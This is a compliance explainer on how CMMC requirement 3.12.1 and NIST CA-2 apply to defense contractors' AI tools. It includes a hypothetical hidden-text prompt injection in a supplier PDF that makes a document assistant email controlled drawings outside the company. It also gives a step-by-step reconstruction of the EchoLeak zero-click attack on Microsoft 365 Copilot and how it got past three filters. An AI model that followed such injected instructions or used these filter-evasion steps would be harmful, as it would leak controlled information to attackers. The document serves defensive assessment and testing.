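# AI security assessment under CMMC and NIST control CA-2: testing adversarial inputs, distribution shift and prompt injection

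## What is CA-2, and how does it relate to CMMC?

CA-2, "Control Assessments", is part of Special Publication (SP) 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for US federal systems. A control is a safeguard, such as a password rule or a filter on network traffic. CA-2 requires an organization to check on a schedule whether its safeguards work. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program through which the US defense department checks its contractors' cybersecurity, includes a shorter version of this requirement, labelled CA.L2-3.12.1. Neither text mentions artificial intelligence (AI). A contractor that runs a language model or an image classifier on a system with sensitive government information therefore has to work out for itself what a periodic check of that system should include.

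### What CMMC protects, and at which level

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. It includes information that a company creates on the government's behalf, according to the Department of War's CMMC page. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and current documents use both.) In a machine shop, CUI is often an engineering drawing. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that nobody can neatly redact such drawings without removing details a supplier needs. Federal Contract Information (FCI) is less sensitive. It is information not meant for the public that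 the government supplies or a contractor produces under a contract.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is the program's legal text. It covers contractor systems that process, store or transmit federal contract information (FCI) or controlled unclassified information (CUI). It also covers systems that provide security for those handling CUI, and systems that the contractor has not isolated from them. It does not cover federal information systems that a contractor operates on the government's behalf, because SP 800-53 applies to those directly. A company with both kinds of system may therefore have to meet CA-2 for the federal systems and the CMMC version for its own.

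CMMC has three levels. The table shows what each demands and what changed when the department suspended part of the program in July 2026.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the 2024 rule | Since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | FCI | 15, from a clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation | The contractor, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor or a third-party assessor, every three years | New contracts may call only for self-assessment |
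| 3 | CUI that attracts the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A government team, every three years | The department mandates no new assessments |

A third-party assessor is a private organization authorized to certify contractors at Level 2. The government team at Level 3 belongs to the Defense Contract Management Agency. At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

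### From the federal catalogue to the contractor

SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, far too many for a small supplier, so NIST made a shorter list in SP 800-171. NIST started with SP 800-53's moderate baseline, the controls for federal systems whose failure would do serious harm. It then removed controls that only a federal agency can perform, that have little to do with confidentiality, or that it expected companies to have in place without being told. Revision 2, of February 2020, has 110 requirements. CMMC Level 2 adopts all 110 and gives each a label. In CA.L2-3.12.1, CA stands for the domain "Security Assessment", L2 for Level 2, and 3.12.1 for the number in SP 800-171.

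These documents differ in legal force. The CMMC rule incorporates SP 800-53 only for its section of definitions, but it incorporates SP 800-171 and the companion assessment guide, SP 800-171A, for the sections that set requirements and govern assessments. A CMMC assessor therefore does not score contractors on CA-2. Under both CA-2 and the CMMC definition, though, an assessment determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

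### CA-2 item by item

Revision 5 of the catalogue (2020) gives CA-2 six items:

- (a) Assessor: select a person or team suited to the type of assessment.
- (b) Plan: write an assessment plan that sets out the controls under assessment, the procedures for judging their effectiveness, and the environment, team and roles.
- (c) Approval: have the authorizing official or a representative review and approve the plan before the assessment starts.
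- (d) Assessment: assess the controls in the system and its environment of operation, at a frequency that the organization sets.
- (e) Report: produce a report that documents the results.
- (f) Distribution: give the results to people or roles that the organization has named.

Because the scope must be approved before the assessment begins, an assessor cannot quietly drop a control after a bad early result. The authorizing official is the federal manager who accepts the risk of running a system, and a contractor has no exact equivalent. The closest under CMMC is the official who signs the annual affirmation, but that person vouches for compliance and has no duty to approve a plan in advance.

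Item (d) contains the three-part test, and a control can pass one part and fail another. For example, a technician may install an email filter exactly as the manual describes, and it may run every day without an error, while a fair share of malicious messages still reach the staff. The filter is correctly implemented but does not produce the desired outcome, and an assessor who reads only the configuration will miss this failure.

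CA-2 also has three enhancements, which are additions that strengthen the basic control:

- CA-2(1), Independent Assessors, requires assessors without a conflict of interest.
- CA-2(2), Specialized Assessments, adds particular kinds of testing, announced or unannounced. NIST's menu includes vulnerability scanning, malicious user testing and data leakage assessment, and it leaves a blank for forms of assessment that the organization wants to add.
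- CA-2(3), Leveraging Results from External Organizations, allows an organization to rely on another body's assessment when that assessment meets stated requirements.

SP 800-171 does not require contractors to meet any of these enhancements. Independent assessment is in the moderate baseline, but NIST left it out because it expected companies to do it without being told. Specialized assessments appear only in the high baseline, and no baseline includes reliance on outside results. A contractor's own staff may therefore carry out the periodic check at Level 2. CMMC in effect made up for the missing independence with third-party assessors, who examined everything.

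### Requirement 3.12.1 and its two objectives

The contractor's version of CA-2 is a single sentence. Requirement 3.12.1 of SP 800-171 obliges a company to "periodically assess the security controls in organizational systems" and determine whether they are "effective in their application". NIST took this wording almost unchanged from FIPS 200, a 2006 standard of minimum requirements for federal systems, so it doesn't mention an assessment plan, approval, a report or distribution of results. An appendix to SP 800-171 maps the requirement to CA-2. Because Revision 2 of SP 800-171 came out seven months before Revision 5 of the control catalogue, SP 800-53, it maps to Revision 4, in which CA-2 was titled "Security Assessments" and lacked the items on selecting an assessor and approving the plan.

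SP 800-171A breaks the sentence into two objectives:

- 3.12.1[a]: the organization has defined how often it assesses its security controls.
- 3.12.1[b]: the organization assesses the controls at that frequency, to determine whether they are effective in their application.

A contractor must satisfy both objectives, since the Code of Federal Regulations counts a requirement as implemented only when all of its applicable objectives are met. A company fails [b] if its policy requires an annual assessment but it last carried one out three years ago. A company that tests its controls every few weeks but has never defined a frequency fails [a]. An assessor can examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms to decide whether the objectives are met. NIST lists the assessment plan among the documents to examine, so the plan that CA-2 requires can serve as evidence at Level 2.

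This duty is separate from the CMMC assessment itself. Every three years, a contractor at Level 2 goes through all 110 requirements and enters the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. To meet one of these requirements, 3.12.1, the contractor must have been checking its own controls between assessments. The rule sets no interval for these checks. A company could write "every three years" in its policy, but its senior official has to affirm continuing compliance every year, and that is hard to do honestly based on a two-year-old assessment.

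Under the rule's scoring method, a contractor that does not meet requirement 3.12.1 loses five of a possible 110 points, the largest deduction for any requirement. The contractor also cannot defer 3.12.1 to a plan of action and milestones, a list of gaps that the company commits to closing within 180 days, because Level 2 allows these plans only for low-weight requirements.

### Why people write "CMMC CA-2"

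The current CMMC rule has no requirement with the identifier CA-2. The phrase "CMMC CA-2" combines the program's name with a control number from SP 800-53. A contractor who means the Level 2 requirement should write CA.L2-3.12.1.

The first version of CMMC probably contributes to the mistake. The department released it in 2020 with five levels and numbered each practice by domain, level and a running number. The duty to assess controls periodically was CA.2.158, and the duty to keep a system security plan, the contractor's description of its system and of how it meets each requirement, was CA.2.157. Shortened to its first two parts, CA.2.158 becomes CA.2, which differs from NIST's CA-2 only in punctuation. The 2 gave the level in the old CMMC, while in SP 800-53 it gives the control's place in its family. Both labels happen to lead to the same duty, so a person who confuses them still finds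 roughly the right text and has little reason to notice the error. Spreadsheets that list CMMC practices beside SP 800-53 controls may also have contributed, but how much either caused the usage is a guess.

The department streamlined the requirements in 2024 after concerns about the complexity of the initial framework, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. The overhaul removed the old numbers, so a policy or contract template that still cites CA.2.158 predates the change.

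### The penetration test at Level 3

Level 3 adds a requirement with a similar label, CA.L3-3.12.1e, where the "e" marks an enhanced requirement from SP 800-172. The contractor must do penetration testing, an authorized attempt to break into a system as an attacker would, at least once a year or when it makes significant security changes to the system. The testing must use automated scanning tools and "ad hoc tests using subject matter experts". NIST left the frequency blank in SP 800-172, and the department filled it in for CMMC.

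CA.L3-3.12.1e derives from a different control, CA-8, "Penetration Testing", so it is not a stricter version of 3.12.1 despite the shared number. Requirement 3.12.1 leaves the method to the contractor, who may satisfy it partly by reading records and talking to administrators. CA.L3-3.12.1e requires penetration testing, and because it mentions experts, running a scanner and filing the output is not enough. It is the only requirement in CMMC's three levels that explicitly calls for someone to attack the system. Few contractors are subject to it, and fewer will be while the suspension lasts.

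### Where the program stands

The department wrote the program rule in 2024, and it took effect on 16 December that year (Federal Register, 2025). A separate acquisition rule brought CMMC into contracts from 10 November 2025, with four phases planned a year apart. In Phase 1, contracts would generally require self-assessment at Level 1 or 2. Phase 2 would add third-party assessment at Level 2, and Phase 3 would add Level 3. By Phase 4, every applicable contract would include a CMMC requirement.

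Phase 2 was due on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July. The main reason was the effect on small businesses, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the department's announcement, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs", a claim that others dispute.

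Program managers received a memorandum with instructions for carrying out the announcement. According to the law-firm account at Mondaq, the department would mandate no new third-party or Level 3 assessments, and officials should amend open solicitations that asked for them and remove such terms from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification. The suspension binds only the department. A prime contractor may have written a third-party assessment into its subcontracts, so a supplier would need to check its terms before canceling one.

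The pause then entered procurement regulation through a class deviation, which lets a whole department depart from the standing acquisition rules. A July revision from the Department of War (2026) already cited the suspension memorandum. On 3 September John Tenaglia, who heads pricing and contracting policy at the department, issued another revision. MeriTalk reported that it directs contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from active solicitations and existing contracts but keep the baseline security obligations. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from policy to a rule that is enforceable and binds contracting officers. The September revision is probably the "Revision 3" in Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, a software vendor's guide, which says that it also changes when contracting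 officers insert the CMMC clause.

The suspension removes the outside assessment for most contractors with CUI, but the security requirements still apply. Under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, the department still enforces SP 800-171 Revision 2 through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. DFARS 252.204-7012, the contract clause that requires contractors to safeguard defense information, also remains in effect. Requirement 3.12.1 is therefore as binding as it was in June.

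The False Claims Act also exposes self-assessments to outside scrutiny. It lets the government recover money from a contractor that knowingly bills it on false pretences, and an inaccurate self-assessment can be the basis of a claim. On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists missing system security plans and inaccurate assessments among the allegations, which covered January 2018 to October 2024. The government did not point to any particular breach. A settlement resolves allegations without proving them, but this one shows that prosecutors will pursue faulty paperwork and missing controls even when no breach is known.

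Whether Phase 2 returns, and in what form, depends on a review by a reform task force, which the department gave 60 days from July. Its members came from the Small Business Administration, the White House and several of the department's own offices, including acquisition, intelligence and legal. Davies promised to make the task force's report public, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). At a conference on 9 September, she presented two findings from more than 1,100 industry responses. The first was that "compliance doesn't equal security", because it checks a company at one point in time. She added that the requirements burden smaller firms more. The second was that CMMC had not dealt with the resilience of manufacturing lines, MeriTalk reported. Both findings are relevant to contractors that use AI on the shop floor, although Davies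 was speaking about cybersecurity in general.

In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) gave more detail on the task force's ideas for the short and medium term. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of that reporting, more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection could come fairly soon. Credit for work under other security frameworks, new deadlines for closing gaps and a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 could take longer. The task force also discussed a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department has adopted none of these options. At the hearing on 18 November, the pause was still in place, and a witness said the task force had concluded that clearer CUI marking would do most to reduce the number of companies that bear the cost.

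In Revision 3, published in 2024, NIST rewrote this requirement, now 03.12.01, to leave the assessment frequency as a blank to fill in. If CMMC moves to Revision 3, the department could set one interval for all contractors, who would no longer be able to choose their own.

### The AI terms

In these assessments, a model is a program that computes its output from numerical parameters its developer fits to example data, rather than from hand-written rules. Predictive AI uses a model to assign a label, score or forecast to an input. Generative AI uses one to produce new content, such as text, images or code. An AI agent is a system that lets a model choose actions and carry them out through software tools.

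Federal bodies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is confusing because researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, while the federal term also covers ordinary software. SP 800-53, SP 800-171 Revision 2 and the 2024 CMMC rule predate the change, so anyone looking for federal guidance on assessing AI may need to search for both terms.

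Suppose a contractor that makes machined parts for the department has installed two AI systems. The first is a predictive parts inspector, which photographs each part and uses an image classifier to accept or reject it. The second is a generative document assistant, which uses a language model to search the company's CUI files, answer engineers' questions and can draft email. The assistant is also partly an agent, because it decides which files to open and prepares messages that may be sent outside the company. The inspector also handles CUI if its photographs show the geometry of a controlled part, even though it looks like ordinary factory equipment.

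## Does CMMC require the AI model itself to be tested?

None of the 110 requirements at CMMC Level 2 mentions adversarial testing, in which a tester deliberately tries to make an AI model fail. A contractor could reasonably conclude that it does not have to test its document assistant or its parts inspector this way. The rule does not settle the question, but that reading is right for most AI tools, except when a contractor relies on a model's behavior to keep CUI from reaching unauthorized people or systems. Under requirement 3.12.1, the contractor must determine whether its controls are "effective in their application", and it is hard to see how it could do so for such a control without testing the model.

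### Two readings of requirement 3.12.1

On the narrow reading, a Level 2 contractor has to meet only the 110 requirements and their objectives, and no objective in SP 800-171A concerns a model's resistance to attack. The department put penetration testing in Level 3, which covers a small group of contractors, so it could have required attack testing in Level 2 if it had wanted to. If Level 2 were read to require a newer kind of attack test, every Level 2 contractor with a chatbot, even a machine shop, would take on a duty that the department reserved for its most sensitive suppliers. A contractor also has to know what it is affirming, since a false affirmation can bring liability under the False Claims Act.

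The functional reading starts from the purpose of the periodic check, which is to determine whether controls are effective. Access controls limit who may open a file, and information-flow controls limit where its contents may go. A language model that can open CUI and write messages may get the contents past both without anyone changing a setting, so reviewing the settings would not reveal the failure. If only a test of the model can show whether the controls are effective, the contractor must run that test. On this reading, it matters little that SP 800-171 never mentions AI, since it doesn't mention most of the products that assessors examine under it.

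A contractor must carry out any checks CMMC requires for its AI tools at least once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "periodically" as a regular interval that the contractor chooses but that "may not exceed one year". The wording of SP 800-171 alone would allow a policy of checking every three years, but that policy fails under CMMC.

### What the rule's definitions settle

The Code of Federal Regulations defines an assessment as "the testing or evaluation of security controls". The word "or" favors the narrow reading, because it allows an assessment without testing. So does the phrase "security controls", because most AI models are not controls. If the parts inspector accepts a cracked bracket, the contractor has a serious quality problem, but it has not leaked CUI or failed a requirement in SP 800-171. An assessor can check that the contractor protects the inspector's photographs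 without asking how often the classifier is wrong.

The inspector may qualify for lighter treatment as a "specialized asset". This category in the rule includes test equipment, meaning hardware and related components that a company uses to test products or contract deliverables. At Level 2, an assessor reviews how the system security plan deals with such assets but does not score them against the other requirements.

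The functional reading relies on a later part of the definition, where the assessor determines whether controls are "producing the desired outcome". The rule limits this otherwise broad phrase by defining an assessment objective as a set of determination statements, taken from SP 800-171A, that together express the desired outcome for a requirement. A model test therefore counts only if it helps the assessor decide whether an objective is met, and general resistance to attack is not itself the desired outcome.

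The definition of assessment refers to the sections on formal self-assessments and certifications, so it may not govern a contractor's own periodic checks. This gives the narrow reading little support, because requirement 3.12.1 has its own test of effectiveness and the formal assessment covers the same controls.

SP 800-171A lets assessors test mechanisms but does not require them to use every assessment method each time. For 3.12.1, the mechanisms to test are those that support the contractor's assessment process, such as planning and reporting tools, so an outside assessor mostly checks that the process exists and runs. For a requirement such as 3.1.3, which covers the flow of CUI, the mechanism to test is the safeguard itself. The case for testing a model is stronger when it starts from a specific requirement that the model could cause the contractor to fail. Requirement 3.12.1 then adds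 a duty to reassess each year.

### What assessors examine in practice

*AI and CUI* (2026), by the third-party assessor Coalfire Federal, describes how the firm approaches tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude at Level 2. The firm treats an AI tool as an asset like any other. If an assistant can read a document library or mailbox that holds CUI, the assistant is in scope, and the contractor must show it in the asset inventory, the network diagram and the system security plan. The assessor then traces where a prompt goes, what the model can reach and where its output ends up.

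Most of the questions on Coalfire's list concern documents and settings, such as whether the plan gives the tool a clear boundary, whether the company can show that it restricts and logs access, and whether it enforces its AI use policy through training and monitoring. The list does not include adversarial testing, which fits the narrow reading. But Coalfire also wants sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (software that blocks sensitive material from leaving) to be "configured and operating rather than only licensed". An assessor who takes "operating" seriously has to see the software block sensitive material.

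This short article comes from one firm, which also sells mock assessments, so it is weak evidence about assessors in general. It does suggest that a contractor preparing for a Level 2 assessment should not expect the assessor to test its language model with attacks. While third-party assessments remain suspended, most contractors will decide for themselves how much to test their models.

Coalfire Federal also says that an employee who pastes CUI into a personal chatbot account has spilled it, regardless of who owns the device. No test of the approved assistant would find this leak. Such use rarely shows up in the technical architecture, and the firm's assessors tend to learn of it from interviews, unapproved accounts and undocumented workflows.

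### Requirement 3.1.3 and the assistant that sends email

Requirement 3.1.3 obliges a contractor to control the flow of CUI "in accordance with approved authorizations". SP 800-171A divides it into five objectives:

- 3.1.3[a]: the organization has defined its policies for controlling information flow.
- 3.1.3[b]: it has defined the methods and mechanisms that enforce control over the flow of CUI.
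- 3.1.3[c]: it has identified the permitted sources and destinations of CUI, inside the system and between connected systems.
- 3.1.3[d]: it has defined the authorizations for that flow.
- 3.1.3[e]: it enforces the approved authorizations.

A contractor can meet the first four with careful paperwork. The fifth concerns what happens when the system runs.

Suppose the contractor has let the document assistant send the emails it drafts. A supplier's quotation arrives as a PDF, and an engineer asks the assistant to compare it with the drawing of the part. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to email the drawing to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The engineer has permission to open the drawing, and so does the assistant while it works for the engineer, so no access control has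 failed. But nobody has authorized the drawing to go to that address. If the assistant sends it, the contractor has not enforced its authorizations, and 3.1.3[e] fails.

Whether the contractor must test the model depends on what it named as the enforcement mechanism under 3.1.3[b]. It may have relied on a line in the assistant's configuration that forbids sending CUI outside the company. An assessor can read that line and confirm that it is active, but only a test can show whether the model follows it when a PDF contains the opposite instruction. SP 800-171A lists the mechanisms that implement flow policy among the things to test, and here the mechanism is the model. Because the need for a test then comes from one of the 110 requirements, even someone who accepts the narrow reading should accept it.

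The answer changes if the contractor has put a mail gateway between the assistant and the internet that releases messages only to approved recipients. The drawing then stays inside even if the assistant follows the instructions in the PDF. The contractor can test the gateway by sending messages from the assistant's account to an unapproved address, and for this objective it doesn't need to know how easily the model is tricked. A gateway that searches for CUI markings is weaker, because the assistant can describe a part's dimensions in ordinary sentences and leave out the marking. Tests of that gateway therefore have to include text that the model wrote.

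A contractor could also require an engineer to approve each message. The tester would then need to check whether engineers notice a wrong recipient or an unexpected attachment when they have forty drafts to review.

The best objection to this argument is that attackers trick people too. An employee who falls for a fraudulent email may send out the same drawing, and assessors do not try to deceive every employee before accepting that a company controls its CUI. The rule's definition of a "user" includes a process that acts on behalf of an individual, which describes the assistant fairly well. If the assistant is a user, the contractor should limit its access and monitor its activity, as with staff.

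The objection holds for an assistant behind a gateway, but not when the contractor's security plan relies on the model itself to refuse prohibited requests. No sensible plan would rely only on engineers' refusal to keep controlled drawings off the internet, and a plan that relies on a language model in this way makes the model a security control. A contractor can therefore reduce its duty to test the model by moving the safeguard outside it, which is usually also better engineering.

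If a test finds a leak, the rule lets the contractor treat it as a "temporary deficiency" if the flaw arose after implementation, can be remedied, has a known fix available or in process, and is recorded in an operational plan of action. Removing the model's permission to send email counts as a fix, even if the contractor cannot make the model refuse every malicious instruction. Failing 3.1.3 deducts one point, while failing 3.12.1, which requires contractors to check their controls, deducts five.

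### AI that a contractor uses and AI that it sells

CMMC covers the document assistant because the contractor uses it on a system with CUI, but the program does not certify products. Suppose the same contractor sells a copy of its parts inspector to an Army depot. CMMC covers the network where the contractor developed the inspector, if CUI was on it. It does not cover the inspector's error rate or resistance to tampering at the depot, so the seller's Level 2 status is not evidence about either.

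Some AI suppliers need no CMMC status. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf items, so a vendor could sell the department a standard AI package without a CMMC assessment of its own network.

### Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress has begun to address AI that the department buys. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy, and the version for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its Section 1513 instructs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, the framework must cover:

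- risks to and from the department's workforce, including insider threats, and the training that staff need
- supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a developer uses to build a model
- adversarial tampering with AI systems
- unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
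- an evaluation of commercial platforms for monitoring and assessing AI systems

The list does not name prompt injection, though "adversarial tampering" could include it. It also omits distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. That omission makes sense in a security law, since a change of lighting on a factory floor can make a classifier fail without an attacker. The section also does not explicitly require anyone to test a model by attacking it. The framework could end up containing strict rules for protecting a model's parameters and little about how the model behaves.

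The law covers AI systems that the department has acquired, and their source code, parameters, development data and the software used to evaluate their trustworthiness. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department. It does not cover the document assistant, because the contractor obtained it for its own use, but it would cover the parts inspector once the Army depot bought a copy.

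Commentators have described the link to CMMC more firmly than the law does. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, states that the department must implement the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC. Coalfire Federal writes that the law directs the department to incorporate it into CMMC. The statute requires this only "to the maximum extent feasible", so the department need not do it where it isn't feasible. The department must also amend its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), "or take other similar action" to bind contractors. Because CMMC itself is under review, it is hard to predict which route the department will take.

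Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The framework must include a timeline, but that timeline won't be available until the framework is written. Crowell & Moring points out that CMMC also began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act and took years to appear in contracts.

The law also requires the department to weigh the security benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development. In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January strategy memorandum from Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that included the line "speed wins". They expect the department to favor speed, and think Congress may have to keep pressing to get a serious analysis of the risks.

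The section's only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department owed the congressional defense committees a progress update. Basumallik and colleagues list the deadline in their July commentary but do not report whether the department met it, and this has not been established. The law does not require publication of the update, so the lack of a public one would not show that the department missed the deadline.

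### Sections 1512 and 1533

Two neighboring sections come closer to requiring model testing, but their requirements apply to the department, not directly to contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, a deadline that also fell on 16 June. The policy must cover threats including "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and data leakage. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. A report to Congress on the department's current practices was due by 31 August.

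Readers who rely on summaries may confuse Section 1512 with Section 1513. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under Section 1512 and describes that section's policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks, but in the statute these elements are in Section 1513. The difference matters to contractors because only Section 1513 directs the department to put requirements into contracts.

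Section 1533 creates a team to assess the AI models that the department uses. The team must develop a standard framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and guidelines for evaluating models the department may buy. Of the three sections, this one deals most directly with whether a model works, but its deadlines are late. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, the framework is due a year after that, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A major system is one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing.

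It is unclear whether the department finished the Section 1512 policy, sent the August report or set up the Section 1533 team on time. A contractor should not cite any of them as an existing standard without obtaining the document.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense authorization act could change these plans, but Congress has not passed it. The version the House approved on 22 July 2026 would create a program to identify, track and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version included a framework for deploying AI models faster on the department's own platforms. The Senate committee's bill would set up a department-wide ecosystem for AI agents,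 according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. As reported, these provisions concern the department's own systems, and none would add a model test to CMMC Level 2.

In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the change of control in Congress after the midterm elections made the outcome less certain. The section numbers may also cause confusion, because a draft from the House Armed Services Committee reuses 1512 and 1513 for other provisions. A contractor that cites either number should include the fiscal year.

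### What is binding, what is guidance and what is planned

A contractor with CUI must meet SP 800-171 Revision 2 today, including for its AI tools. At Level 2 it must check its controls at least once a year and enforce its authorizations for the flow of CUI. If it relies on a model to enforce those authorizations, it needs evidence of how the model behaves. During the suspension, program managers may still require additional cybersecurity protections where law and regulation allow, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). A contractor should therefore check whether its contract requires a model test.

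The fiscal 2026 act also restricts which models a contractor may choose, regardless of test results. Coalfire Federal reads Section 1532 as barring contractors from using certain foreign AI, including DeepSeek's, in work on the department's contracts.

CA-2 and NIST's draft overlays adapting SP 800-53 controls to AI are guidance for a contractor's own systems. They can help a contractor design a test and defend its choices, but a CMMC assessor cannot deduct points if the contractor ignores them. The Section 1513 framework and the contract rules meant to follow from it are still planned, and they would apply to AI that the department acquires.

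## What must the assessment cover that a vulnerability scan does not?

A vulnerability scan looks for known flaws in software. An AI model can leak a drawing or accept a cracked part even when the software has none of these flaws. The periodic assessment must therefore also cover how the model responds to hostile or unfamiliar input, and what the rest of the system then lets it do.

### What a scan inspects

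A scanner sends requests to each machine on a network to find out which ports are open (numbered channels on which programs accept connections) and which programs answer. If it has a login, it can also read the installed software and security settings. It compares software versions with a database of published flaws, most of which have a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and compares settings with a recommended configuration. The contractor gets a list of missing patches, unsafe settings and exposed services, ranked by severity.

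CMMC Level 2 has a separate requirement for these scans, 3.11.2, and under 3.11.3 the contractor must fix the flaws they find. AI systems need scanning as much as any other system, because a language model runs on a server with an operating system, a machine learning library and usually a web interface, any of which may have a published flaw. But if a company files only scan reports as evidence for requirement 3.12.1, it has shown that it patches its software, which is a small part of what 3.12.1 covers.

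A flaw in ordinary software is usually a mistake in the code. The developer fixes it in a new version, and a scanner can look for machines still running the old one. A language model computes its answer from its parameters and all the text it has received, so no single line of code determines whether it follows an instruction in a supplier's PDF. The same fully patched version may handle one document correctly and follow hidden instructions in the next. Similarly, the parts-inspection model may misjudge a bracket because someone replaced a lamp and the lighting changed. A vulnerability scan gives the same results before and after either failure.

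Some vendors sell "AI vulnerability scanners" that send prepared attack prompts to a model. These tools test the model's behavior, so a contractor should list them with its prompt injection tests rather than with the scans under 3.11.2.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company called Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it answers questions with the help of the user's own messages and files. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published accounts:

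1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains no malware, and its instructions read like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and gives all of it to the model.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive details from the files into a web address in its answer. A second filter should remove outside links but does not recognize this one.
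4. The employee's program loads the address automatically, as it would an image. A rule restricts such requests to approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker.

The attack works without the employee clicking on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). Copilot had permission to read the files because the employee did, but not to pass them to a stranger.

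Reddy and Gujral match each step with SP 800-53 controls, including least privilege (AC-6), information flow enforcement (AC-4), boundary protection (SC-7), system monitoring (SI-4) and several audit controls. They do not list RA-5, the control for vulnerability scanning. Requirement 3.1.3, on the flow of CUI, comes from AC-4, so a contractor whose Copilot leaked a drawing this way would have had a problem with one of the 110 requirements.

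A customer's vulnerability scanner could not have found EchoLeak, even though the flaw has a CVE number. Its entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, is tagged "exclusively hosted service" and has a dash in place of the affected version. The vulnerable part of Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, so there was no installed version for the scanner to compare. Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, a few weeks before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. A contractor's scan report would have looked the same in February, when the attack worked, as in June, when it no longer did.

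Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponized prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. But those who did it were researchers, and Microsoft found no evidence that real attackers had used the flaw. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His account is more worrying for a contractor, because if he is right, EchoLeak is a fairly ordinary example.

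A contractor's own tests probably would not have found the whole attack chain, since it took specialists to get past three safeguards in a row. But they could have shown that Copilot mixed strangers' emails with internal files when it answered a question, which made the chain possible. To check for this, a tester sends an employee a harmless email from an outside account, with an invented fact about a project, and then asks the assistant about that project. If the invented fact turns up in the answer, outsiders can put text in front of the model. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Microsoft has reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

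The same paper has a table of defenses and the attack steps that each should stop. The table is useful as a list of ideas, but it is not test evidence because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

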